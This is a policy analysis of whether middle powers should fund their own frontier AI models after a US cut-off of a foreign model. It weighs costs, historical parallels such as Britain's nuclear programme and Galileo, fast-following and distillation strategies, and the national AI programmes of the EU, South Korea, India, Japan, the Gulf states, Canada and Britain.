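The loss from being cut off from foreign models grows with the size of the economy, while a frontier model costs about the same no matter who builds it. Building one is therefore easier to justify for a bloc of countries than for a single middle power. A cheap programme is also much easier to justify than an expensive one, as long as it would keep services running after a cut-off.

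Nobody can estimate these numbers with much confidence. The June cut-off is a poor guide to how much damage another would do, because customers had had the new models for only three days and kept the older ones. It may not help much in estimating the likelihood either. Fortune (2026) suggests that the order may have had more to do with Anthropic, which President Trump had called a "Radical Left AI company", than with foreigners' use of its models. If so, other governments have little evidence for judging their own risk. A long cut-off aimed at an ally would be far more damaging, but none has happened so far.

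The formula also leaves out that the chance of losing access to AI and the harm from losing it are likely to rise together. The United States would be most tempted to withhold AI from a country during a serious dispute or a war, when that country would need it most. People pay more for fire insurance than their average loss from fires because a fire could ruin them. A government might reasonably spend more on its own model than its expected loss from being cut off, for the same reason.

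The example also leaves out other factors that favour building. A country with a working model of its own gets better terms from its suppliers, even if they never cut it off. The model may also earn money. If its developer made $50 billion a year from customers, the net cost in the example would fall to $75 billion and the break-even loss to $750 billion. Private investors might pay part of the remaining cost, as they do in the United States.

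The formula's other omissions weaken the case for building. The project might fail, and if it had only an even chance of reaching the frontier, the break-even loss would double to $2.5 trillion. The government would pay for years before it had any protection, and it could still be cut off afterwards because it would need foreign chips. The formula also compares building with doing nothing. A government that already keeps a good open-weight model ready has avoided much of the loss, so a frontier model can save it only the rest.

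The formula also leaves out how building a model affects people in other countries. If an additional frontier developer raises the risk of a serious accident or makes rivals less careful, much of the harm falls on them, so a government could apply the formula correctly and still make the world less safe.

On these figures, a single middle power would struggle to justify a frontier programme as insurance alone. Doing so would require a much higher chance of a cut-off, a cheaper way to the frontier or large benefits from the model in ordinary years. Modest spending is easier to defend. With a 10 per cent chance of a cut-off each year, France would break even on annual spending of €655 million if that spending let it avoid a loss of €6.6 billion when a cut-off happened.

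### Nuclear weapons, satellites and chips

States have lost access to important foreign technology before, and several of them built their own. The closest parallel may be the end of American nuclear cooperation with Britain. British scientists worked on the wartime atomic bomb project, and in 1944 President Roosevelt privately agreed with Winston Churchill that cooperation would continue after the war. Most members of Congress did not know about the agreement when they passed the McMahon Act in 1946, which barred the United States from sharing nuclear weapons information with any other country. Like the June order, the law cut off allies even though it was not aimed at them.

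Britain decided to build its own bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, had already argued for one with a "bloody Union Jack on top of it" after an unpleasant conversation with the American secretary of state. Britain tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957. The Soviet Union's first satellite had alarmed Washington, and in 1958 the two governments signed an agreement that restored cooperation between Britain and the United States.

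Building therefore worked as a way to bargain, but it took twelve years and did not give Britain lasting independence. Britain soon planned to rely on an American missile, Skybolt, which the United States cancelled in 1962. Britain then bought American Polaris missiles for its submarines, which still carry American missiles today.

Advocates of building tend to leave out Canada, which took part in the same wartime project and was cut off by the same law, but never built a bomb. It had American protection and less interest in being a great power. Losing access clearly mattered to Britain's decision, but it was not enough on its own to produce a new nuclear state.

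Satellite navigation shows how such a programme can continue after the original grievance has been resolved. In May 2000 the United States stopped deliberately making the civilian GPS signal less accurate. The European Union still approved its own system, Galileo, two years later, and offered the first services in 2016. China joined Galileo as a partner in 2003 but also developed its own system, BeiDou, which reached worldwide coverage in 2020. The end of the June controls on Fable 5 may likewise do little to stop programmes that have already begun.

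When Britain left the European Union, it lost guaranteed access to Galileo's secure signal for government use, but this time it chose not to build its own system. It spent some money studying one, which officials expected to cost £3 billion to £5 billion, then dropped the idea in 2020 to look for cheaper options. That decision is roughly consistent with the sum above for a country whose alternatives are good enough.

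The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. Within a year, the Chinese company Huawei was selling a phone with a fairly advanced processor made in China. In 2024 the Chinese government set up a chip investment fund of 344 billion yuan, then worth about $47 billion. But China had created the first such fund in 2014, so the controls accelerated an existing policy. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies still owned only a small share of the world's AI compute. If a country with China's money, engineers and home market has not caught up after three years, a smaller country should expect catching up to take a long time.

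In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) also compare frontier AI to military aircraft, arguing that a country which buys aircraft but cannot design them will always rely on a foreign partner. They are right, but most air forces accept this dependence and buy foreign jets because designing a modern fighter costs more than independence is worth to them.

### Why few states built the bomb

The political scientist Scott Sagan gave three explanations for nuclear programmes in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996). In the security model, states build the bomb because they face a threat they cannot otherwise deter, and each new arsenal may lead a neighbour to want one. In the domestic politics model, the bomb serves people inside the country, such as scientists who want funding, officers who want a larger role or politicians who want votes. In the norms model, states seek or reject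 the bomb because of what it symbolises. Sagan's examples include France, whose leaders saw the bomb as a mark of a great power, and Ukraine, which gave up the weapons on its soil partly to be seen as a responsible new state.

All three models have counterparts in AI. Cyber defence fits the security model, although Europe's main complaint is that an ally might withdraw its help. The domestic model fits much of the lobbying. The head of Upstage, a South Korean AI company, said that the American curbs made the case for sovereign AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic curbs make the case for sovereign AI, Upstage chief says* points out that Upstage would gain if the government agreed. Several French politicians who reacted to the cut-off named French companies they thought deserved support. Talk of winning the race fits the norms model.

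The mix of motives affects what could persuade a state to stop building its own model. A reliable promise of access to foreign models would ease a defence ministry's fear of losing a service, but it would not satisfy a company that wants public contracts or a president who wants a national champion. If domestic politics and prestige are the main causes, programmes will continue even when the United States keeps access reliable.

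In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There were at most seven by 1975, including Israel, which has never declared its arsenal, and India, which had carried out a single test. There are nine today. South Africa also built six bombs and later dismantled them. Most of the around thirty states that have explored building nuclear weapons have not built them.

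Cost was one reason some countries did not build nuclear weapons. Sweden had a serious programme but gave it up in the 1960s, in part because the bomb would have taken money from the rest of its armed forces. Another reason was that the United States promised to defend countries that could have built weapons, such as West Germany and Japan. Where such guarantees were not enough, it applied pressure. In the 1970s it pushed South Korea to cancel the purchase of a French plant that could have produced plutonium, and it forced Taiwan to stop similar work. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, made it normal for countries not to build nuclear weapons and brought in inspectors to check that they didn't.

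Kennedy's forecast was conditional on diplomacy failing, so it would be unfair to call it simply wrong. Forecasts that many more states will develop frontier AI may similarly be right about how many have a motive but overstate how many will follow through, especially if others try to dissuade them.

Frontier AI differs from nuclear weapons in several ways, and two of them suggest that fewer governments will develop it than have a motive to. A small nuclear arsenal can deter a far stronger enemy, and a bomb design from decades ago still works, whereas a state has to keep spending to stay at the AI frontier. A state can also download a fairly good substitute for a frontier model, which was never possible with nuclear weapons.

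Other differences from nuclear weapons make states more likely to build their own models. A successful AI company can sell its model around the world and attract private investors, whereas bombs earn nothing. No treaty limits who may train a frontier model. The United States could use chip licences to discourage new developers, as it once used nuclear supplies, but it would find it hard to offer an AI guarantee as convincing as its military one. American soldiers in West Germany helped make the promise of protection believable because an attack on the country would have killed them too, but nothing comparable backs a promise never to cut off access to a model.

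Governments also broadly agreed that the spread of nuclear weapons was dangerous, even when they wanted an exception for themselves. Many do not see the spread of frontier AI this way. The French Council says scientists are far from a consensus that the most advanced models are dangerous, and it treats distrust of open-weight models as a threat to competition. An argument that persuaded Sweden not to build nuclear weapons would be harder to make to a government that sees a frontier model mainly as a source of growth and independence.

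## What it costs to reach the frontier, and the cheaper routes

The most expensive training run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which many governments could afford. Staying at the frontier costs tens of billions a year, because a developer also has to pay for data centres, researchers and many experiments, then repeat it all on a larger scale for the next model.

### From one training run to a year's spending

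Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* that the cost had grown two- to threefold a year for eight years, and expected the largest models to cost over $1 billion by 2027. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) now puts the growth at 3.5 times a year, but the record-breaking runs of the last three years suggest slower growth. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to show that the most expensive known training run as of July 2026 cost about ten times as much as GPT-4 did in 2023, which means the record roughly doubled each year. Companies publish little about their newest models, though, so the true record may be higher.

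These estimates count only the electricity and the part of the chips' working life that the final run uses up, but a developer needs the whole cluster. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, according to a consultancy's figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. The final run is also a small part of the work, since Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments. Reports that a Chinese company trained a strong model for a few million dollars are misleading because they leave out these other costs, even when the figure is right.

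Total spending is a better guide to the costs a new frontier developer would face. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple what it spent in 2025. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That quarter's spending exceeded the total for the first half of the year, which was $8.945 billion according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

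### Power, data, people and AI agents

Even a well-funded government cannot build a large data centre quickly. Epoch AI estimates that one that draws a gigawatt, enough power for about a million American homes, takes around two years to build. A government that decided today to build one would be training on it in late 2028, by which time the frontier will have advanced.

Data is easier to get, at least at first, because anyone can collect much of the public text that models learn from. Later rounds of training use scarcer material, such as problems written by paid experts and records of how customers use a product. A new developer has no customers, so it has to buy more of this material or train on a stronger model's answers.

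Researchers are hard to replace because much of what they know is unpublished. When they change companies, they bring their methods, which Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, calls "basically somewhat legal industrial espionage". Leicht, an analyst connected with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks this way of catching up may soon stop working because the leading companies increasingly keep their internal teams separate.

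Chips may not be enough without the right people and products. SpaceXAI is one of the five American companies with the most compute, yet it rents some of that compute to Anthropic, for $1.25 billion a month according to Leicht. Leicht takes this as a sign that coming second at the frontier doesn't pay.

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now do much of the coding at the leading companies. Leicht expects them to make up most of a frontier developer's workforce in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing for investors, that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

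A newcomer would have to rent AI agents from the companies it wanted to catch up with, and Anthropic already limits how its most advanced models can be used to develop frontier models. It is uncertain how much this dependence would slow a newcomer. Agents can write code faster than people, but testing a new training method still takes chips and time.

### Leicht's $500 billion budget

Leicht published a budget for a joint middle-power project days after the June cut-off. The project would start with the European Union, Canada and Australia, and remain open to Britain, Japan and South Korea. Governments would provide most of the money, but the project would run like a private company. Officials in each capital would handle the politics and stay out of the research.

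| Item | Cost over four years | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion | About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts |
| Political support | $80 billion | Electricity subsidies, payments to host regions and to people AI harms |
| Staff | $65 billion | Seven founders, about 150 senior researchers and 3,000 others |
| Rented and repurposed compute | $25 billion | Work before the new data centres open |
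| Acquisitions | $25 billion | Roughly half of the members' existing AI industry |
| Energy | $13 billion | Running costs, new generation and grid connections |
| Foreign AI agents | $3 billion | Access for the first 18 months |

The items total $486 billion to $511 billion, or about $125 billion a year. These are one analyst's estimates, and Leicht says the compute figures "might be off by a lot" but are probably the right order of magnitude. He presents the budget as either a plan or a demonstration that the idea is hopeless, and doesn't expect governments to adopt it.

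Some of the figures look too high. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost at about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, so 5 to 6 gigawatts would cost $150 billion to $180 billion. Leicht adds a premium because the project would be inexperienced and buying in a crowded market, but the premium is very large. The pay figures don't quite add up either. Senior researchers would earn $5 million to $8 million a year, so 150 of them would cost at most $4.8 billion over four years, but the budget allots $10 billion.

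Leicht's allowance of $3 billion for running energy looks too low. At the American prices and usage rates in Epoch AI's data-centre cost model, it would run the completed data centres for about one year. Industrial electricity in Europe costs roughly twice as much.

Compute makes up a little over 60 per cent of the budget, similar to its share of spending at AI companies. Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026) summarises Epoch AI estimates of 57 to 70 per cent for Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

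The total is also close to what a single American company has planned. Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure, with about $448 billion of that spent before the end of 2030, according to *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). But Anthropic had $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, while the middle-power project would start with none. Governments would own the resulting company and, if it succeeded, could later sell shares in it, as Leicht suggests by comparing it to the aircraft maker Airbus.

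Even $500 billion might not keep the project at the frontier. OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, after roughly tripling its capacity in each of the two previous years. At that pace, OpenAI would reach the project's planned 5 to 6 gigawatts around the end of 2026. The project could manage with less at first because it would have few customers, and about half of OpenAI's compute goes to serving customers. But if OpenAI tripled its capacity once more, the project would lose that advantage.

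OpenAI may not be able to keep tripling its compute. Epoch AI points out that the leading developers' compute has been growing faster than the world's supply of AI compute, which can't continue for long once they use most of that supply. If their growth slowed, the state's project would have a slower-moving frontier to catch, but it would be competing with them for the same scarce chips.

The spending would continue after four years. Epoch AI's cost model implies that an American cloud company would spend about $40 billion a year to maintain a fleet of this size without expanding it, counting electricity, replacements for worn-out chips and the cost of capital.

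The demand for electricity would be manageable if the members shared it. Figures in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* imply that 5 to 6 gigawatts would take about a sixth of Britain's generating capacity, a tenth of France's or a twentieth of Japan's. Leicht proposes spreading the data centres among places with spare power, such as Scandinavia, France and Australia. He expects a frontier model within two years of the launch if things go well. Since a gigawatt data centre takes about that long to build, the project would have to do most of its early work on rented machines.

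### The need for American chips

A project to escape American control would depend on American chips. Leicht's budget assumes Nvidia chips, and the main alternatives, from Google and AMD, are also American designs. The United States could stop the project with the same kind of licence requirement it used on Fable 5. There would be less legal doubt this time, because a chip is plainly a good that crosses a border.

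States can't easily avoid the high cost by turning to China. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* finds that data centres are cheaper to build in China but that export controls leave them with less efficient hardware. A project that used Chinese chips would also depend on Beijing's permission.

Leicht gives some reasons why Washington might allow the sales. Nvidia wants more customers and has far more influence with the administration than Anthropic does. Chips are also less obviously dangerous than a model that can hack, and many American officials may not take the project seriously enough to block it, though that would change if the project began to succeed.

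To protect the chip supply, Leicht proposes a counter-threat that he calls a "coercion shield". If the United States stopped selling chips to the project, the project's members would stop supplying things that American AI depends on. The main one is the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines. If South Korea joined, the members could also withhold memory, which accounts for 63 per cent of the component cost of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

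The members would ask only that the US let Nvidia keep selling to a willing customer. Leicht hopes that Nvidia, which would suffer first, would make their case in Washington.

The threat has several weaknesses:

- **It may not include memory.** Leicht doubts that South Korea or Japan would reliably join, because both depend on American military protection. Memory is the threat that would hurt soonest, since every new AI processor needs it. Chipmakers already own many ASML machines, which would keep working for some time unless ASML also stopped servicing them.
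- **It would hurt the project too.** Nvidia's chips come from factories in Taiwan that use ASML's machines. If those factories slowed down, there would be fewer chips for everyone, including the project.
- **The United States can retaliate elsewhere.** It could threaten trade or defence cooperation, or offer one member data centres and an exemption from export controls in return for leaving. Leicht would make members commit money that they could not take back, which would make leaving costly but not impossible.
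- **It uses up bargaining power.** ASML's position might otherwise win Europe guaranteed access to American models. A country can hardly use the same threat to demand both reliable access and the chips to build a competitor.

The shield might still work for a few years if the US government thought the project harmless. It would be least reliable when the project was close to the frontier, which is when the government would have the most reason to stop it.

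### Fast following

A fast follower is a developer that aims to stay a fixed time behind the frontier. It learns from published research, the leaders' former employees and using the leaders' products. It also avoids paying for many of the leaders' failed experiments.

Waiting makes training cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research finding that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49 per cent more performance each year. If both trends hold, the cost of matching a model *m* months after its release, as a share of what the leader paid, is:

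(½)^(*m*/8) ÷ 1.49^(*m*/12)

After a year, this comes to 0.35 ÷ 1.49, or about 24 per cent. By then the leader has moved on to a more expensive model, and the last column of the table assumes that the leader's training costs grow 3.5 times a year.

| Months behind | Cost as a share of what the leader paid for that model | Cost as a share of the leader's newest training run |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62 per cent | 41 per cent |
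| 8 | 38 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 12 | 24 per cent | 7 per cent |
| 24 | 6 per cent | 0.5 per cent |

This is a rough guide, because it covers only final training runs and assumes that the follower can learn the better methods, some of which are secret. Even so, the cost depends heavily on the length of the lag. A government content to be a year behind could pay about a fifteenth of the leader's current training bill, but one that wanted to be only four months behind would pay two-fifths. In both cases the bill would grow as fast as the leader's.

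Earning enough to cover this cost is difficult. In *Import Imperatives* (April 2026), Leicht worries that a follower's costs will stay at some fraction of the leader's while most of the revenue goes to the leader. China's developers already have this problem. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

### Distillation

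Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is one reason followers can keep up for less than the table implies. Before training, engineers discard the answers that fail their checks. Worked solutions are especially useful because the weaker model learns the steps as well as the result. Without distillation, a follower would have to pay experts for these solutions or have its own model find them by long trial and error.

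The method needs a fairly capable model to start from and continued access to a better one. The better model's owner can close suspicious accounts, hide the model's reasoning or withhold its newest model. Copying alone also won't produce a model better than the one being copied.

In the April essay, Leicht says fast followers rely on a mixture of genuine innovation, quick replication and "shameless distillation". The mixture matters to any country planning to follow the frontier, because the more it depends on distillation rather than its own innovation, the faster it would fall behind once the leaders stopped outsiders from using their best models.

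A middle power could also distil a stronger model with its owner's permission. Chatham House suggests partnerships with developers such as Google DeepMind or DeepSeek to make smaller models that are cheaper to train and run. The owner would still decide how much the smaller model may learn from the stronger one.

### Adapting open-weight models

The cheapest route is to adapt a model that someone else has paid to train. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that adapting one to a national language or a particular field costs under $10 million, and that the infrastructure to run such models for government costs tens to low hundreds of millions.

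Adaptation can make a model much better at Korean law or Swiss tax forms, but it usually doesn't make the model much more capable overall. Broader improvement would take the large-scale training the government was trying to avoid. The country also has to wait for somebody else to publish a better model. Leicht doubts that companies will keep giving away their best models when they need to earn money from them.

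Governments can also restrict this route. In July 2026, reports that the United States might restrict access to Chinese open-weight models prompted two public protests. One was a letter on behalf of 179 start-up founders and companies. The other was a joint statement from a group including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and France's Mistral, which argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite case in Washington that week. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of weights they have lawfully obtained, along with the chips to run them, rather than count on downloading them later.

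### Betting on a new architecture

Some researchers hope to avoid the spending race by finding a different kind of AI. Today's frontier models are large language models that improve with more compute and data. A design that learned as much with far less of both would make much of the leaders' hardware unnecessary. AMI Labs in France and LawZero in Canada are pursuing alternatives.

Leicht considers these reasonable long shots but a poor basis for a national strategy. Searching for a new method takes many experiments, so the companies with the most compute have an advantage. A new method would probably also work better with more compute, and the leaders could adopt it as soon as they understood it.

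In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then, Epoch AI's index of the best models' abilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way. So a new method can matter a great deal, but this one came from a company that was already leading. DeepSeek published the weights of its own reasoning model, R1, about four months after OpenAI's release. A small laboratory that made a similar discovery might have as little time before its rivals caught up.

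### Is a fast follower worth having?

Leicht argues that a country doesn't need its own fast follower, whether or not the United States restricts access to the best models. If the United States kept them for its own government and a few favoured buyers, followers could neither distil them nor learn much by using them, while the leaders would use their private AI agents to pull further ahead. A second-best model would be of little use against an opponent with the best. If access stayed open, a country could buy the best models and spend its money on using them well.

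The argument is strongest for cyber defence, where relying on a model several months behind the frontier can leave a country exposed to attackers with the best tools. In a joint British and American test in July, the best closed models took full control of the target program on about 20 of 41 tasks, while the open-weight Kimi K3 did so on none.

But the dilemma leaves out that access can change suddenly. Fable 5 was available on 11 June, gone the next day and back on 1 July. A country with a follower could buy American models in ordinary times and switch to its own when it lost them. Its model would gradually fall behind during a long closure, but hospitals and tax offices could keep working while the government looked for something better. In the April essay, Leicht himself suggests that European allies could keep a company like Mistral as a shared fallback. Even in June he supported encouraging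 followers, provided it did not take a huge public project.

Access can also be partly restricted. A government might get a new model a month late, or without its hacking abilities. A follower model would then be useful for most work, and would strengthen the government's position in negotiating for the access it lacked.

The more serious objection is that open-weight models already provide most of this protection for almost nothing. A European model a year behind the frontier would be worse than a Chinese model that anyone can download today. It would be worth paying for mainly if China's developers stopped publishing their weights, or for work that a government could not entrust to a model whose training it had not seen. Both are good reasons for a modest programme, since a team that has trained large models before can expand much faster than a new one can be assembled in a crisis.

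Leicht also warns that a follower can make a government complacent. Ministers who have put a few hundred million into a national champion may keep hoping it will reach the frontier, and meanwhile push public offices and companies to use its weaker models. By the time they admit it won't catch up, they may have missed the chance to negotiate good terms for access to frontier models.

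## What national programmes are building

Most governments with an AI programme are paying for data centres, research or models that handle local languages well. Outside the United States and China, none has committed the money and chips to train a frontier model and then keep up with newer ones. These programmes will probably produce no new frontier developer by 2030, though one is possible.

Announced totals often overstate the size of the programmes because they include private investment that a government only hopes to attract. In February 2025 the European Commission launched InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI. Of that, €150 billion was a pledge from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of about 70 companies led by an American venture capital firm. When Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, asked about the pledge, a spokeswoman said investors "stand ready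 to activate" the money and gave no further details.

### The European Future AI Initiative

The newest programme, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), sounds the most like a frontier developer. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. It combines public computing capacity with private investment, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Its laboratory will be a non-profit and should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

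The EFAI laboratory's initial funding is a little over €1 billion. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports that private partners have promised €800 million of that over five years and that governments will provide computing time. The rest is probably the public contribution. €1 billion would have covered less than two weeks of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026.

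The only published figure for the computing time is 100 million GPU-hours a year, where a GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI chip. The figure comes from Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an automated summary of a French trade site's article. That much computing time equals about 11,400 chips running nonstop all year. Leicht's $500 billion proposal would use 3 million chips, about 260 times as many.

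That is still a lot of compute for a research laboratory. SK Telecom's consortium used at most 2.7 million GPU-hours to train A.X K1 in South Korea, so EFAI could repeat that run 37 times a year. If its chips are similar to Nvidia's H100 and run at 40 per cent of their top speed, a year's allowance comes to about 1.4 × 10²⁶ calculations. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵, so EFAI could train one model with about seven times GPT-4's compute if it ran no other experiments all year.

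Its founders don't seem to intend that. Le Fil IA describes a laboratory for open research into new architectures, such as models that learn how the physical world behaves. CFG, a Brussels think tank, commented on an earlier EU plan for a frontier laboratory. It argued that a public-private non-profit can take on riskier research than a company that needs profits, and that the organisation should have enough money to scale up what it discovers.

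EFAI's present budget of about €200 million a year is too small for it to be a frontier developer, so another organisation would have to scale up its discoveries. If EFAI publishes them, a company in San Francisco or Beijing could do that as easily as one in Paris.

### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union's larger investment is in data centres. On 30 July 2026 it invited bids to build up to seven "gigafactories", large computing centres for training AI. Eighteen member states support the plan, which aims to raise more than €30 billion, according to Loupia's *IA : Bruxelles débloque 5 milliards d’euros pour rattraper Washington et Pékin* (2026). The Commission first planned four gigafactories, each with around 100,000 of the latest chips, according to the announcement reproduced in EOC's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment*.

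Seven centres of that size would have 700,000 chips. A current Nvidia chip has a little over twice the computing power of an H100, so the seven centres would roughly match the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The budget is also plausible, since seven clusters of 100,000 chips at $3 billion to $5 billion each would cost $21 billion to $35 billion.

The funding is much less certain. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) counts only about €1 billion as committed. Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories* reports that the EU will invest €5 billion and that France's planned contribution includes €100 million. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Digitale Souveränität* puts the available public funding at nearly €10 billion. These figures are consistent if member states roughly match the EU's €5 billion and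 have so far committed only a small part of the total. Bidders such as Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the company that owns Lidl, would have to provide the remaining €20 billion or so.

Even a fully funded network might not produce a frontier model. The Commission wants the centres to train very large models, but also to support open collaboration and industrial uses. A company training a frontier model would need several of the seven centres largely to itself for months. The governments that paid for those centres would have to turn away their own universities and start-ups, perhaps to benefit a company in another country.

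In late November an EU envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). Few of the gigafactories, if any, are likely to be fully working by spring 2028, when the longer deadline ends, and they will run on American chips.

Smaller European machines also depend on American chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*, describes LUMI-AI, which the EU's supercomputing body and six countries are funding. Bull, a French state-owned company, will build it in Finland with European cooling and networking, but with chips from the American company AMD. Canadian researchers and start-ups recently got access to the EU's supercomputers. Loupia (2026), in *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre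 ses supercalculateurs*, notes that the EU and Canada together still fall short of the giant American data centres.

### Europe's funds and Mistral

Nineteen EU countries also plan to put more than €10 billion into industrial AI, according to *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026), using an EU procedure that lets governments subsidise a shared project more generously than usual. *IPCEI AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Dutch enterprise agency RVO, lists a "sovereign foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model that others can adapt, alongside data processing, models for particular industries and tools for putting AI to use. The money is spread across all of these, so the sum available for a general model will be much smaller than €10 billion.

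The Commission is also preparing a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, which could buy shares in companies working on AI, chips or satellite communications, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The fund doesn't exist yet, but its investments might suit an AI developer better than a research grant, because a developer needs large sums with few conditions on how to spend them.

Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, SPRIND, is instead running a €125 million competition, Next Frontier AI, which supports several new laboratories and drops the weaker ones as it proceeds. Like EFAI, SPRIND is looking for alternatives to current methods. The winners would have to raise far more from private investors to train a frontier model.

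The French company Mistral is Europe's best candidate for a frontier developer because it already trains and sells large models. It raised €3 billion in September 2026 in a record round led by Samsung, as Euronews' *Mistral AI erhält drei Milliarden Euro in Rekordrunde mit Samsung* (2026) reported. That was about as much as Anthropic was spending on compute each month. Mistral had also borrowed $830 million in March to equip a data centre near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia chips.

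At the Paris conference in December, Mistral and ASML promised to develop more European computing capacity for advanced models. Mistral also agreed to work with Airbus on low-emission aircraft, and with BMW and Siemens on models for vehicle design and crash simulation. These projects could bring in steady income, but they don't require a model as capable as Fable or GPT. Mistral looks more like a fast follower with good industrial customers than a company about to overtake OpenAI.

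### South Korea, India and Japan

South Korea has the most direct programme for building a national model. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver, SK Telecom, LG, NC AI and Upstage, to compete for chips, data and other support from a budget of about 530 billion won ($390 million). It asked them to reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of leading foreign models and planned to eliminate teams in stages until two remained.

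In the first round, in January 2026, the ministry dropped Naver and NC AI. Naver's model processed images with a component whose weights came from Alibaba's Qwen, and the ministry decided that the model didn't qualify as independent. A start-up, Motif Technologies, later joined the three remaining teams. The independence rule makes sense for a state that wants to be able to rebuild its own model, but it makes catching up harder because the teams can't build on the best open weights.

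LG's K-EXAONE scored 32 that month on the index run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, while the best closed models scored about 50. That was a good result for a small programme but well short of 95 per cent. South Korea should have more chips in future, since Nvidia agreed in 2025 to provide 260,000. But most of these are for companies such as Samsung, Hyundai and Naver, which have other uses for them.

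India spreads its support more widely. The IndiaAI Mission has about 104 billion rupees ($1.2 billion) over five years for computing, data, skills training and start-ups as well as models. It offers developers subsidised time on a shared pool of more than 38,000 chips. Sarvam AI, one of these developers, released a 105-billion-parameter model in early 2026, aimed largely at Indian languages and speech. A model that farmers and officials can talk to in their own languages would be valuable even if it never approached the frontier.

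Japan's plan is larger. In December 2025 its government was preparing to put about ¥1 trillion ($6.4 billion) over five years into a new company with engineers from SoftBank and Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI developer. The first year's budget set aside ¥387 billion for domestic models, data and AI for robots. The company aimed to build a model with a trillion weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3 already has nearly three times as many, though the number of weights is only a rough guide to ability.

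Japan has private money on the scale that frontier AI requires, but SoftBank, which holds it, has mostly chosen to spend it in California. It has invested tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI.

### The Gulf states, Canada, Britain and Switzerland

The Gulf states have more money and electricity for developing AI than any other middle powers. In the United Arab Emirates, the Technology Innovation Institute develops the Falcon models, and a state university in Abu Dhabi develops K2. The university adapted the first version of K2 Think from Alibaba's Qwen, but has since trained a 70-billion-weight model from scratch.

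The United Arab Emirates' planned one-gigawatt data centre with OpenAI would have room for at least 500,000 current Nvidia chips. That could support a serious attempt to build frontier AI, but OpenAI and Oracle will operate the centre, and the United States licenses the chips. In November 2025, the United States approved the sale of up to 35,000 advanced chips to G42, the Emirati company building the centre, and the same number to Saudi Arabia's state-owned Humain.

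Saudi Arabia's Humain trains Arabic models, and in early 2026 it invested $3 billion in xAI, now SpaceXAI. The investment gives the country a small stake in a frontier developer, without control, for much less than it would cost to build one.

Canada set aside C$2 billion for AI computing in 2024 and promised up to C$240 million of it to Cohere, a Toronto company that makes models for businesses and governments. Cohere was to spend the money on capacity in a new Canadian data centre run by CoreWeave, an American company. In April 2026 Cohere announced a merger with Germany's Aleph Alpha, with backing from the group that owns Schwarz Digits. The merger gives Cohere European customers and possibly more compute. But Aleph Alpha had already stopped competing to build large general models, so the two companies together are still far from the frontier.

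Britain has no programme to build a national frontier model. Its Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million to support British companies, and its most powerful public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has about 5,400 chips. Google DeepMind does much of its research in London, so Britain has the people to staff a frontier developer, but it would have to persuade many of them to leave an employer with hundreds of times as much compute.

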